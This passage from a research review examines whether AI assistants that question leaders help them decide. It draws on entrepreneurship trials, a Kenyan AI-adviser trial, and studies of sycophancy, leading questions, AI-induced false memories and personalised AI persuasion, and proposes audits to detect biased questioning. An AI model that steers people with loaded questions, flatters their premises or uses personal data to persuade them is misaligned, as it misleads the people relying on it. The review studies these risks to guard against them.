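| Le and colleagues | Estimate house prices | Accuracy and reliance on AI | More accurate and less overreliant with evidence for every option | – |
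| Benk and Miller | Find themes in word sets | Accuracy and decision criterion | Equal accuracy; lower criterion with recommendations | 48.5 seconds with evidence, 28.9 with a recommendation |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Replace an ingredient | Following wrong suggestions | Less overreliance with cognitive forcing | 30-second wait in one design |
| Tao and colleagues | Accept or reject writing suggestions | Acceptance of flawed suggestions | 41% with justifications, 65% without | About 5 minutes, compared with 2 |
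| Park and colleagues | Consider work and life priorities | Number of reasons | Most with questions plus information | At least 5 minutes in every group |
| Tarvirdians and colleagues (Reflecti-Mate) | Reflect on a major life decision | Language and perceived support | More varied language with a user profile | At least 10 turns with either chatbot |
| Córdova and colleagues | Choose a job candidate | Unanimous correct choices | 56.5% with AI, 32.6% without | At least 5 minutes in every group |

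None of these experiments tested whether people could say what would change their decision (one of the three signs of understanding described earlier) or defend it afterwards without the AI. Tao's students gave reasons, but they could still see the AI's suggestions when they did.

The remaining sign is whether people can handle new cases on their own. Researchers have measured this in studies of other kinds of AI help. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that show how the AI's reasoning differs from what a person would probably think. These improved people's decision-making skills more than ordinary explanations did. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), conversations with an AI made people believe less misinformation but gave them no lasting skill at spotting it.

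That second study also found that people whose AI asked guided questions tended to be better at detecting fake news before they got any help (a correlation of 0.46), while those whose AI gave the answer at the start tended to be worse (−0.31). The sample was small, and people who were already good at the task may have had different conversations, so the correlations don't show that the questions taught anyone.

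Researchers could test the missing sign quickly. After a group like those in Córdova's experiment had voted and the chat had closed, each member could write down one fact that would have changed their vote. The researchers could then check these answers against the ratings.

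## Does being questioned help people who run organisations?

People who run organisations often have to make decisions without knowing the right answer, and they live with the results for months or years. Researchers have studied several ways to help them, including courses, workshops, coaching, mentoring and AI advice. Some of these studies tracked revenue and survival, which laboratory experiments can't do. None of the studies described here compared leaders who were asked questions with leaders who were given advice about the same decision, so the evidence for questions is indirect.

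### Teaching founders to test their ideas

The strongest trials involve a course for founders. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial with 116 Italian start-ups. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combines that trial with three new ones, for a total of 759 firms. In each trial, the researchers randomly assigned firms to one of two versions of the course. The versions had the same number of sessions and covered the same tools, and each instructor taught both.

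One of the tools was the business model canvas, a one-page chart of a firm's customers, costs, revenue sources and so on. Founders in the ordinary version used it to get an overview of their business, while those in the "scientific" version also had to explain why its parts would create value and how they were connected. They then turned this theory into hypotheses and learned to test them with interviews, surveys and experiments.

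One London founder sold consumer electronics. He theorised that customers know little about technology and just want to solve a particular problem, so he should advertise solutions instead of products. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for specific devices and left the others as they were. He reported that the cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and that memory cards grew to a third of his business.

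Research assistants telephoned the founders about every four weeks, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London. The table shows how firms in the scientific version differed from the rest. A "radical change" is a major change to what the firm offers or who it offers it to.

| Trial | Firms | Closures (percentage points) | Radical changes per firm | Revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 | +0.26 | +€10,799 |
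| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 | +0.01 | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 | −0.47 | +€3,254 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 | −0.04 | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 | −0.05 | +€6,999 |

The effect on closures is the most convincing. It is in the same direction in every trial, and chance alone would rarely produce a combined difference this large (p = .001). The scientific founders also closed their ventures about 2.7 weeks earlier.

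The first trial found that the course made founders change direction more often, but the later trials did not replicate this. In the combined data, founders taught the scientific approach were 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one radical change and 3.7 percentage points less likely to make more than two. Too few founders in the first trial changed direction more than once to show this pattern.

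The revenue result is less certain. The combined difference is statistically significant (p = .03), but many firms earned nothing, while the highest earner took in about €1.49 million. That firm alone could raise its group's average by about €3,900, more than half of the estimated effect.

Camuffo and colleagues count the extra closures as a benefit because founders stop spending time and money on ideas that won't work. Nobody can know what any particular closed firm would have earned, but the revenue averages include closed firms, and the scientific group still earned at least as much as the other group. If the course had mostly led founders to close good businesses, the scientific group's average revenue should have been lower, at least over a longer period than these trials covered.

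When researchers randomly assign hundreds of firms to groups, they can compare the groups even though they can't check individual decisions. AI laboratories make too few major releases for a comparison like this.

### Why the course led to more closures

Camuffo and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. A founder believes the current idea will succeed with probability p, and commits to it if p is above a threshold t. If p is below t, the founder considers the next idea and estimates q, the probability of success that idea is likely to have after some investigation. The founder switches to the new idea if q is above t and closes the venture if q is below t.

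The course could affect this choice in two ways. A founder with a clear theory of the problem knows what a solution should look like and can search for it more efficiently, which raises q. Founders also notice more ways an idea could fail and demand better evidence before they commit, which lowers p or raises t. The researchers call this second effect "methodic doubt". More efficient search alone should reduce closures, so the researchers conclude that doubt had the larger effect.

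Suppose a founder's threshold for committing to an idea is a 0.6 chance of success. She puts the chance at 0.7, so she commits. If explaining her theory makes her notice that she has never asked customers what they would pay, her estimate might fall to 0.5. She will then switch to her next idea if she expects it to reach 0.65, and close the company if she expects it to reach only 0.55. The laboratory head's decision changed in much the same way when she became less sure of the safeguards.

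The explanation fits the data, but the researchers developed it after seeing the results. It also doesn't show that doubt improves every decision. Too much doubt can lead a founder to abandon a good idea, or a laboratory head to delay a safe and useful release.

Questions were only part of the course. Instructors prompted founders in the scientific group to explain their reasoning. This is a form of self-explanation, and it may have helped them for the same reasons it helps students. But the instructors also taught the scientific method, showed founders how to design tests and told them whether a proposed test matched the hypothesis. Research assistants also phoned founders in both groups every month and asked open questions about how they made decisions, so any benefit from those conversations would have gone to both groups. The trials therefore measure what the scientific method added for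 people who were already answering regular questions about their business.

Its value may also depend on how settled a firm's plans are. *When do Entrepreneurs Benefit from Acting Like Scientists?*, a study of 261 British entrepreneurs, found that the scientific approach led firms with well-developed strategies to fine-tune them and less developed firms to reconsider the core of theirs. An assistant might likewise have different effects on a head who is still choosing a release policy and one who has already told customers the date.

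### Facilitators and coaches

Some established services for managers rely more heavily on questions. In group model building, a facilitator asks a team what causes what and draws the answers in one diagram. A laboratory's diagram might link early release to revenue, revenue to spending on safety research, and early release to the chance of misuse. Colleagues could see where they disagree, and the head of the laboratory could check her own assumptions about what causes what.

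Participants commonly report that they learned something, agree more with each other and feel more committed to the plan. Much of this evidence comes from individual cases without a comparison group, and from people's own ratings. A team that spends two days together might agree more afterwards even without a diagram. Agreement is also a doubtful measure of success, since a team can agree on a diagram that leaves out the most important risk.

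Executive coaches also work largely by asking questions, and researchers have tested coaching in randomised trials, including some with an AI chatbot as the coach. These trials tend to measure whether people reach their own goals or feel more capable. Such measures suit a manager who wants to delegate more, but they are little help in judging whether a strategic goal was worth having. If the head told a coach she wanted to release the model by June and then did so, she would count as a success even if the release was a mistake.

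### When mentors give advice

Experienced people can also tell founders what to do, and there is good evidence that this helps. Sariri (2025), in *The Economics of Advice*, studied 253 technology start-ups at the Creative Destruction Lab, a programme where investors mentor founders. The 192 mentors were venture capitalists, who invest on behalf of a firm, and angel investors, who invest their own money.

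Every eight weeks, founders proposed objectives for the next eight. Mentors gave feedback in private meetings, then debated in front of the founders and settled on three objectives for each start-up. Each mentor could then commit four hours to helping a start-up achieve its objectives.

Simply comparing start-ups that had more mentoring with those that had less would be misleading, because mentors may pick start-ups that would have done well anyway. Sariri avoided this problem by using differences in mentors' availability. The programme's managers had matched founders with suitable mentors, but some of those mentors missed later sessions because of other commitments. Their start-ups therefore got less help, for reasons that probably had nothing to do with the start-ups' quality.

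Sariri used these clashes to estimate that each extra hour of mentoring made a start-up about 3% more likely to raise more outside money than the typical start-up in its field, and about 1% more likely to be in business four years later. A simpler analysis gave a similar estimate for funding, 1.3 percentage points per hour. At that rate, the four hours from one more mentor would raise the average probability of beating the typical start-up's funding from 43% to about 48%.

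One weakness of the method is that the programme dropped start-ups that no mentor chose to help, so those that lasted longer had more chances to meet suitable mentors. Sariri addressed this by repeating the analysis separately for each session and got consistent results. Diary clashes are still a less secure basis for comparison than random assignment, and the study can't show which part of the mentoring helped.

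It does show that mentors told founders to analyse the market and run experiments, whereas founders tended to prioritise carrying out their ideas and acquiring resources. Sariri sums up the mentors' message as "do less and learn more". The scientific course taught founders much the same thing, and the assistant's questions led the laboratory head to do so by phoning the testers. A good adviser would also have told her to phone them. When a leader is about to act on an untested assumption, prompting her to test it may matter more than whether the prompt is a question or a recommendation.

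### An AI adviser in Kenya

An AI adviser is much cheaper than a panel of investors, but the main trial of one had uneven results. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs through Facebook advertisements. The median participant was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Their firms included poultry farms, fast-food stands and shops offering internet access and printing, and most made a monthly profit of about $15 to $340.

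The researchers randomly gave about half of the participants an assistant on WhatsApp, based on GPT-4. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions, explained the benefits of each and how to carry it out, and let users ask for more detail by typing a number. The researchers had given it information about small businesses in Kenya, so that it would suggest relatives or a local savings group, instead of venture capital, to someone who needed money. This was recommendation-led assistance, although people could also use it to think through a choice, as one restaurant owner did when considering a new menu.

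The other entrepreneurs got written business guides, which people rarely use. Only one of the 640 participants mentioned the guide when describing changes to their business. Giving the other entrepreneurs a guide made it less likely that the AI group would report better results just because they had received help.

Over the next two months, the entrepreneurs reported their profits and revenue in four surveys. On average, access to the assistant had no detectable effect. The estimated gain was 0.05 SD, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.16, which rules out a large average benefit but not a modest one.

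The researchers had planned in advance to compare entrepreneurs who were doing better than the median before the trial with those who were doing worse. The stronger performers did about 15% better with the assistant than without it, and the weaker performers did about 8% worse. In an earlier draft, Otis and colleagues gave these effects in standard deviations:

- Stronger performers gained 0.19 SD, with a plausible range from −0.02 to +0.38.
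- Weaker performers lost 0.09 SD, with a plausible range from −0.15 to −0.03.
- The gap between the two effects was about 0.27 SD, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.48.

The weaker performers' loss is more certain than the stronger performers' gain. In the appendix to the published version, Otis and colleagues corrected for having tested several effects at once. The p-value was .02 for the loss and .09 for the gain, which is above the usual .05 cut-off. The figures also depend on the entrepreneurs' own reports of their earnings and cover too short a period to show whether the weaker performers later recovered.

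### Choosing among suggestions

The difference could have arisen because weaker performers asked worse questions, received worse answers, or ignored the advice. Otis and colleagues examined the messages and found that weaker and stronger performers asked similar questions, got similar suggestions, and were about equally likely to change something because of them.

Weaker and stronger performers differed in what they chose to do. The average user received nearly two dozen suggestions. Weaker performers were especially likely to follow generic ones, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which can reduce profits if they don't suit the business. Stronger performers found changes that fitted their situation, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

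Suppose an adviser offers ten suggestions, five that would raise profits by 10% and five that would lower them by 10%. An owner who picks one at random can expect no change. An owner who picks a good one 80% of the time can expect to gain 6%, and one who picks a good one 30% of the time can expect to lose 4%. The average effect across these two owners is close to zero, even though the list helps one and harms the other.

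If this is what happened in Kenya, poor judgement about which advice to use held back the weaker performers. More advice would not have helped them and might have given them more ways to go wrong. The mentors in Sariri's study did much of this choosing for the founders by arguing about the options and leaving each founder with three objectives.

The explanation is less certain than the trial's main results because the researchers randomly assigned access to the assistant, but not the choices people made with it. They also describe the analysis of messages as exploratory. In the earlier draft, they attributed the losses to weaker performers seeking help with harder tasks. Stronger performers may also have had more money or time to put a good idea into practice.

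The assistant might have helped more by asking questions. Suppose an owner sells 100 meals a day for 200 shillings each, and the ingredients for each meal cost 150. She makes 5,000 shillings a day before other costs. If she cuts the price by 10%, she makes only 30 shillings a meal and has to sell 167 meals a day to earn the same amount. Asking her how many more meals she would need to sell could stop her from making a bad mistake.

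But the trial doesn't show that such a question would have worked, because nobody in it got a question-led assistant. An owner who keeps no record of her costs couldn't answer it, and the weaker performers may have lacked the knowledge to answer it well. An assistant might have helped them more by explaining how to work out their margins, by warning them that discounts often lose money, or by asking clarifying questions about their costs and then making fewer, better-chosen suggestions. A trial would need to compare these approaches with probing questions.

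The laboratory head also has to choose among suggestions, but she gets less feedback than the Kenyan owners, who could at least see their takings fall after a price cut. She may not know whether she judges release decisions well. A model newer than GPT-4 would probably offer fewer harmful suggestions, so her choice among them would matter less. But it might still give generic advice, such as releasing in stages, that doesn't suit a model whose copies she can't recall.

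### Preparing founders to meet a mentor

An AI can also ask the questions and leave the advice to a person. Huang, Easterday and Gerber (2025), in *AI That Helps Us Help Each Other*, built a system that prepares new founders for meetings with a mentor. They tried it at a university incubator for students starting businesses, with one mentor and eleven founders, eight of whom were starting their first business.

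Before each meeting, a chatbot asked the founder about the project, including its customers, current focus and plans. It compared the answers with a list of common risks based on earlier research into how mentors coach, then asked about the risks that seemed to apply. One founder wanted to connect artists with local fairs. The chatbot asked how she would get her product to artists and what evidence she had that her plan might work, and she later admitted she hadn't thought about it.

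The founder then chose which risks to discuss with the mentor. The mentor saw a summary, the full conversation, and the risks the founder had left out. He found the omissions revealing. When one founder left out the risk of untested assumptions, the mentor suspected that the founder was afraid to show people his idea. In the meeting, the founder confirmed this and said that someone had stolen an idea from him before.

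Founders and the mentor said their meetings were more focused and went deeper. The mentor could also correct the chatbot's list of risks. He added one about teamwork after the chatbot failed to flag that two co-founders were pursuing separate ideas. Such corrections would be useful for AI strategy, where no list of questions is likely to be complete.

The system had problems too. Some founders distrusted it when it contradicted them, and others expected answers because they were used to getting them from ChatGPT. One gave it very little information out of habit. As a result, it sometimes raised risks that founders had already dealt with, and the mentor had to spend part of the meeting filling gaps. He also checked its summaries because he worried they might contain made-up information.

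The study is a small, early test of a design. It had no comparison group, seven of the founders already knew the mentor, and nobody measured whether the businesses did better. The participants reported the benefits themselves, and some of those benefits may have come simply from preparing for the meeting, which a written form could also have prompted.

A laboratory could use the same arrangement before a meeting about a release. The assistant would question the laboratory's head about the safeguards and the drawbacks of waiting, and an experienced adviser would see which risks she wanted to discuss and which she had left out. The adviser could then give her his frank expert judgement, and could notice if the AI's questions had missed something.

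But she might answer less honestly if she knew who would read the conversation. Several of Huang's founders said they were more open with the chatbot than with mentors because they didn't feel judged, even though the mentor could read the whole transcript. A head who doubts her safeguards has more to lose from admitting it, particularly if the reader sits on her board. The laboratory would have to decide whether she can keep some answers private, and the adviser can't question any answer she withholds.

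## Can an AI's questions mislead the person who answers them?

An assistant can ask the laboratory head sensible questions and still leave her worse off. She may check less because the conversation felt thorough, or the questions may steer her to a conclusion she thinks she reached herself. The assistant may also ask poor questions because it has misunderstood her. Researchers have studied all three dangers, but mostly with AI that gave answers or argued for a position, so there is less evidence about questions alone.

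### Less checking after a helpful conversation

In *Is That Clear?*, people who answered an assistant's clarifying questions saw less need to double-check its work. The experiment also measured whether they actually checked less. The researchers gave each of 180 people three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half answered two clarifying questions before each reply, and the other half got the replies without questions. The researchers planted a mistake in two of every three replies. Each mistake broke a requirement in a brief that stayed on the screen.

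In one case, the person needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. The faulty reply followed their preference but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
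| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty replies where people named the mistake | 38% | 30% |

The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance, but the others are statistically reliable.

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the replies that followed questions matched people's stated preferences and so gave them fewer reasons to ask for changes. As a rough check, we can apply the signal detection measures introduced earlier, counting an accepted correct reply as a hit and an accepted faulty reply as a false alarm. Sensitivity was about 0.56 without questions and 0.66 with them, while the criterion fell from 0 to −0.38. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any reply, without making them worse overall at telling correct replies from faulty ones.

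But people were worse at catching mistakes in the parts of a decision they had just discussed. Each decision had three parts, and the assistant asked about two of them. When the mistake was in one of those two, people accepted 60% of the faulty replies and named the mistake in 23%. When it was in the third part, they accepted 43% and named the mistake in 37%. People who got no questions accepted 39%, so nearly all of the increase came from mistakes in the parts the assistant had asked about.

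A vague suspicion did not protect people either. When they later recalled suspecting a problem without identifying it, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 90% of the time, compared with 92% when they had noticed nothing. Trust ratings for the assistant did not differ reliably between the two groups, so a laboratory probably couldn't detect this problem by asking its leaders how much they trust the tool.

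The researchers suggest that answering a question and seeing the answer used may make a topic feel settled, or that people may be less critical of a reply that fits their preferences. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for probing questions because an assistant that only asks questions gives no tailored reply, so only the first explanation would apply to it. After ten minutes of questions about what the testers knew, the head might think the safeguards had been dealt with, even though nobody had asked what the testers tried.

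No one has tested whether an AI's questions can mislead the person who answers them. In an experiment by Danry and colleagues, questions helped people notice flawed reasoning, which suggests the opposite, but those questions were about the flaw itself. Researchers could test this directly by planting a mistake in each part of a release plan, having leaders answer probing questions about some of the parts, and recording which mistakes they catch.

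The finding applies most directly to an assistant that asks questions and then writes something. Suppose it asks the head which customers should get the model first, then drafts a plan that puts those customers first but gives the testers one week instead of the month she required. She may miss the error because the plan reflects her answer. The researchers suggest that an assistant could show which requirements it has checked, run extra checks on the parts built from the user's answers, and ask the user to compare the result with their requirements. They did not test these remedies, but other experiments have found that making people think before accepting advice reduces overreliance.

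### Questions that contain the answer

A famous example of steering comes from Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates tries to show that a person can discover a truth without being taught. He draws a square with two-foot sides and asks an enslaved boy, who has never studied geometry, how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says four feet, but sees from the drawing that this gives sixteen square feet instead of eight. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits that he doesn't know.

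So far, Socrates has been testing the boy's own proposals. He then puts four of the two-foot squares together, draws a diagonal across each one, and asks whether the diagonals cut the squares in half. The boy agrees. The four inner halves each have an area of two square feet, so together they make a tilted square with an area of eight. The diagonal is therefore the side they wanted, 2√2 or about 2.83 feet long. The boy did the counting, but Socrates took the important step of drawing the diagonal.

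The boy could check the result, because the pieces would not have added up to eight if Socrates had drawn the wrong line. The laboratory head often has no such check. The question "If a rival releases first, won't customers settle on its model for years?" leads her to a conclusion just as quickly, but she cannot tell from the conversation whether that conclusion is true.

Questions can also create false memories. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Some then answered 25 yes-or-no questions in a survey, in a scripted chat, or in a chat with a language model instructed to agree with their answers and reinforce them. Five of the questions were misleading. For example, one referred to a security camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off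 the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. A control group got no questions at this stage. The table shows the percentage of the five false details that people in each group later remembered.

| Group | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Agreeing chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The survey alone doubled the immediate rate of false memories, and the scripted chatbot did not differ reliably from it. The wording of the questions was therefore enough to mislead people. The agreeing chatbot misled people more, but it also told them they were right and elaborated on the false details, so its extra effect can't be attributed to the questions.

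The experiment used a 2024 system and tested memory for a video, not judgement. But similar wording could easily appear in a strategy session. For example, the question "When the testers approved the defences against fine-tuning, did they have any reservations?" assumes that the testers examined those defences. The head might say no and later remember an approval that nobody gave.

### What persuasion research says about questions

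AI can change people's opinions in conversation, and can be more persuasive than human experts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults changed their political opinions more after talking to a persuasive AI than after reading a message it had written. The effect was 41% larger with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found, in four experiments with 6,923 people, that AI systems were more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers. The researchers attribute the advantage to how quickly AI supplies information. When they limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

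This kind of persuasion relies on giving people information. According to *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), models instructed to persuade rely even more on information and largely stop using techniques that encourage reflection. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* describes follow-up work on the conversations that talked people out of conspiracy theories. The effect disappeared when the AI tried to persuade people without offering counterevidence. An assistant that asks questions and supplies few facts may therefore influence a leader's opinions less than one that argues.

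An AI's questions may influence people without seeming persuasive to them. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) studied how people and language models change each other's positions, and found that probing questions were the models' most common strategy. These questions had a 45% success rate in shifting people's positions, compared with 50% for logical arguments, but only 31% of people rated them as persuasive. The rates don't show that the questions caused the shifts, because the models chose when to use each strategy and people might have changed their minds anyway.

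Opinions and actions can respond to different things. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a strategy based on information was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting people to sign a petition. A release is an action, so research on attitudes can't establish how easily an assistant's questions could push a leader into one.

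### Conclusions that feel like one's own

If an assistant recommends a delay, the head knows the view is the assistant's and can ask what it might have missed. But if its questions lead her to a delay, she reaches that conclusion from her own answers, so she may look for faults in her own reasoning, where she is least likely to find them, and overlook the choice of questions. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), an ethical framework for AI that behaves like a person, similarly argues that people don't defend themselves against warm framing and gentle repetition because they don't experience them as pressure.

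An AI's questions could plausibly mislead the person who answers them, but the evidence is indirect. As earlier sections noted, people who justify a belief tend to hold it more strongly, and people who learned from a Socratic tutor felt better prepared than their test results warranted. In the false-memory experiment, all three kinds of misleading questioning initially made people more confident in their false memories. A week later, only the group with the agreeing chatbot was still more confident than the control group. The lasting confidence seems to have come from the chatbot's agreement rather than from the questions alone.

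None of these experiments compared a conclusion reached through questions with the same conclusion given as advice, so it is unclear whether questions make a conclusion harder to give up. Researchers could test this by using questions to lead one group to a mistaken release decision and recommending the same decision to another group. They could then reveal the mistake and see which group was slower to change its mind.

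### What an interview fails to capture

Even an assistant that isn't trying to steer the head needs some idea of what she knows and cares about, and a long conversation may provide less of this than it seems to. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* found that interviews did not reliably improve predictions of how people would answer dilemmas. GPT-5 was right 40.0% of the time with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants was right 40.7% of the time.

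The researchers then had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, look for the cause of the wrong predictions. For 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives, so the predictor had usually not overlooked a clue. By contrast, the transcripts raised the predictor's success rate at identifying a person's Myers-Briggs personality type from 33% to 54%.

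An assistant might similarly learn that the head is conscientious and dislikes conflict without learning how she weighs a small chance of disaster against her customers' needs. If it assumes that a conscientious leader favours caution, it may spend the session testing her reasons for a delay when she intends to release. The interviews covered general psychological topics, so an interview about releases might work better. The assistant could also test its profile of her by predicting her answers to a few invented cases. If its predictions are no better than guesses based on what most leaders would say, it should stop relying on the profile and ask her directly.

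Yet personal details that are a poor guide to someone's choices can help an AI influence those choices. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people with some experience of investing to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The researchers chose stocks that people could defensibly rank in any order and assigned the AI a ranking to argue for. For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their values and circumstances, such as their job, household income and age.

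With this personal context, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it, and their new rankings were closer to the AI's. The researchers had assigned the AI's ranking without regard to merit, so moving towards it didn't mean a better decision. Matching the AI's style to people's personalities had no reliable effect. People who got the personal arguments said the AI had influenced them more, but they didn't rate it as more trustworthy or more likely to be right.

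The experiment shows how someone could use personal answers to persuade the person who gave them. It doesn't show that the questions themselves steer people, because the AI openly argued for its ranking. A question-led assistant would collect far more about the head than her age and income, and a later version, or anyone who obtained the record, could use that information to argue for a release. Rahman and colleagues had instructed the AI to remind people regularly that the decision was theirs, but the personal arguments still worked, so a question-led assistant needs better protection than such reminders.

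### Agreeing with the leader's premises

An assistant can also misjudge what the head needs by accepting whatever she says. Researchers call this sycophancy. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave four models business decisions with a deliberate flaw in the instructions:

- A product meant to relieve loneliness around the world would count as widely adopted if it gained 100 users in its first month. Three models accepted this target, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet challenged it.
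- A company wanted to move half of its bottle customers to tubes without losing any bottle sales. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude challenged this, GPT-5.1 noticed the problem but tried to comply, and DeepSeek 3.2 Chat accepted it.
- A manager wanted to invent a cause for an incident to meet a customer's deadline. All except DeepSeek refused.

The models most often accepted the flaw that involved neither impossible arithmetic nor open dishonesty, and mistakes in strategy are often of that kind. But the test used only one scenario for each type of flaw, and newer models have replaced all four models tested, so the results can't show how often a current assistant would go along with a leader's mistake.

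In the same study, a model's advice followed the requirements better when management experts answered its clarifying questions, scoring 4.53 instead of 3.15 on a five-point scale. But the advice seemed equally ready to put into practice whether or not anyone had answered the questions. Managers could therefore learn little from a confident, detailed plan about whether the model had understood the problem. Another AI model gave these scores, and its ratings agreed only moderately well with those of 16 managers.

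A question-led assistant can be sycophantic without saying it agrees. If the head says that the safeguards are adequate, the assistant can ask how she will announce the launch, what price she will charge and which customers should come first. Each question is useful, but by asking only these, the assistant treats the adequacy of the safeguards as settled.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found sycophancy in nearly all of them. The sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation but not how much their opinions changed. The lack of effect on opinions should not reassure a leader who starts out wrong, because agreeing with her does harm by leaving her opinion unchanged.

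### Possible safeguards against biased questions

The simplest safeguard is a rule against leading questions. *SparkMe* (2026), a paper on an AI interviewer, counts a question as leading if it introduces new content, takes something for granted or judges the person's answer. The chatbot that agreed with witnesses did all three. A separate model can read the transcript and grade each question against this definition.

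However, this definition, like Reflecti-Mate's rules, would forbid the question about what the testers knew. A strategy assistant could be allowed to raise new considerations but not to assume unverified facts or praise an answer. Researchers have begun to test models on this kind of task. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) examines whether GPT-4o can recognise common mistakes in interviewers' questions, and how its own questions compare with those of human analysts when both try to avoid a mistake. But checking questions one at a time can't reveal whether the selection of questions is one-sided.

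Showing why the assistant chose each question would help guard against a misleading selection. For example, it could tell the head, "You said you would delay if the chance that the safeguards hold fell below 88%, and the answer to this question could bring your estimate below that." She can check that reason against her own numbers, but she couldn't check "this seems important." A model can invent a reason after choosing a question, so the reason should come from the calculation that selected the question.

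The closest test of this idea concerns persuasion. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people are less persuaded by a chatbot when they learn that it intends to persuade them. That is encouraging for disclosure in general, but a biased assistant may have no persuasive intent to disclose, and its developers may not know that its questions are biased. The people in the stock experiment also changed their rankings even though they sensed that the AI had influenced them.

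A second assistant with the opposite brief could ask what the first one left out. One would look for mistakes in the case for releasing the model, and the other in the case for delaying it. None of the studies described here tested such a pair. The AI facilitator in the experiment by Córdova and colleagues sometimes argued for a neglected option, but the trial didn't isolate the effect of those arguments. If both assistants ran on the same model, they might overlook the same things. Opposing briefs could also create false balance. If the safeguards have plainly failed, clever questions about the downsides of waiting could make a clear decision look close.

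Finally, the laboratory could keep a record for others to inspect. It should include the questions the assistant rejected, because a transcript can't show what it chose not to ask. An experienced reader can catch gaps, as the mentor did in the study by Huang and colleagues, but reviewers who share the head's assumptions may miss what she missed.

Reviewers could learn more by running the session again with the same facts, but with someone playing a head who wants to delay the release. If the assistant challenges the release in both sessions, either its questions are biased or the facts favour a delay, and the reviewers have to judge which. If it mostly asks each head how to carry out the plan she already prefers, it is being sycophantic. Reviewers don't need to know the correct decision about the release to use this test, and a laboratory could run it before a leader relies on the assistant.

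## Is there time for questions when a decision is urgent?

Questions take time, and a laboratory head in an emergency may have only minutes. In the experiment by Asher and colleagues, Socratic tutoring nearly doubled the length of a practice session. Researchers have begun to test how time pressure affects people's use of AI, though so far with systems that give answers. Older studies of executives and fire commanders describe how experienced people decide quickly without AI.

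### Advice before or after a first answer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) had people play doctors to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules, and the player prescribed one medicine. One alien's symptoms included migraine, thirst, bloating and brain fog. Under the rules, brain fog leads to low blood pressure, and players could give tranquillisers to a patient with low blood pressure, migraine, thirst and bloating. A second medicine also worked but covered fewer symptoms, so it earned half a point.

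An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some players saw its advice along with the puzzle. Others had to answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. In the second of two experiments, 316 people played for 20 minutes, some with a 60-second timer on each puzzle. The table leaves out a group that got a random mix of formats. Overreliance is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed.

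| Help | Average score (0–1) | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, no AI | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| No timer, advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| No timer, own answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Timer, no AI | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Timer, advice first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Timer, own answer first | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without the timer, seeing the advice before answering made no reliable difference. With the timer, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle, but they followed more of the bad recommendations. They scored about the same as people who answered first, presumably because they also followed more of the good recommendations. If the AI had been wrong more often, they might have saved time but lost accuracy. The laboratory head can't make this trade-off with confidence, because nobody knows how often an assistant is right about strategy.

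Answering first resembles the start of a question-led session, where the head gives her own reasons before the assistant contributes. The experiment suggests that this step takes a little time and offers some protection against bad advice, even when people are in a hurry. But neither format included questions, and everything people needed to solve the puzzles was on the screen.

In the other experiment, with 159 people, the timer switched on and off every five minutes, and overreliance on advice shown first did not reliably increase under time pressure. People who had worked against the timer also kept their hurried habits after it disappeared. A head who has just dealt with an emergency might rush the next decision too, even if it can wait.

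### When people start with the AI

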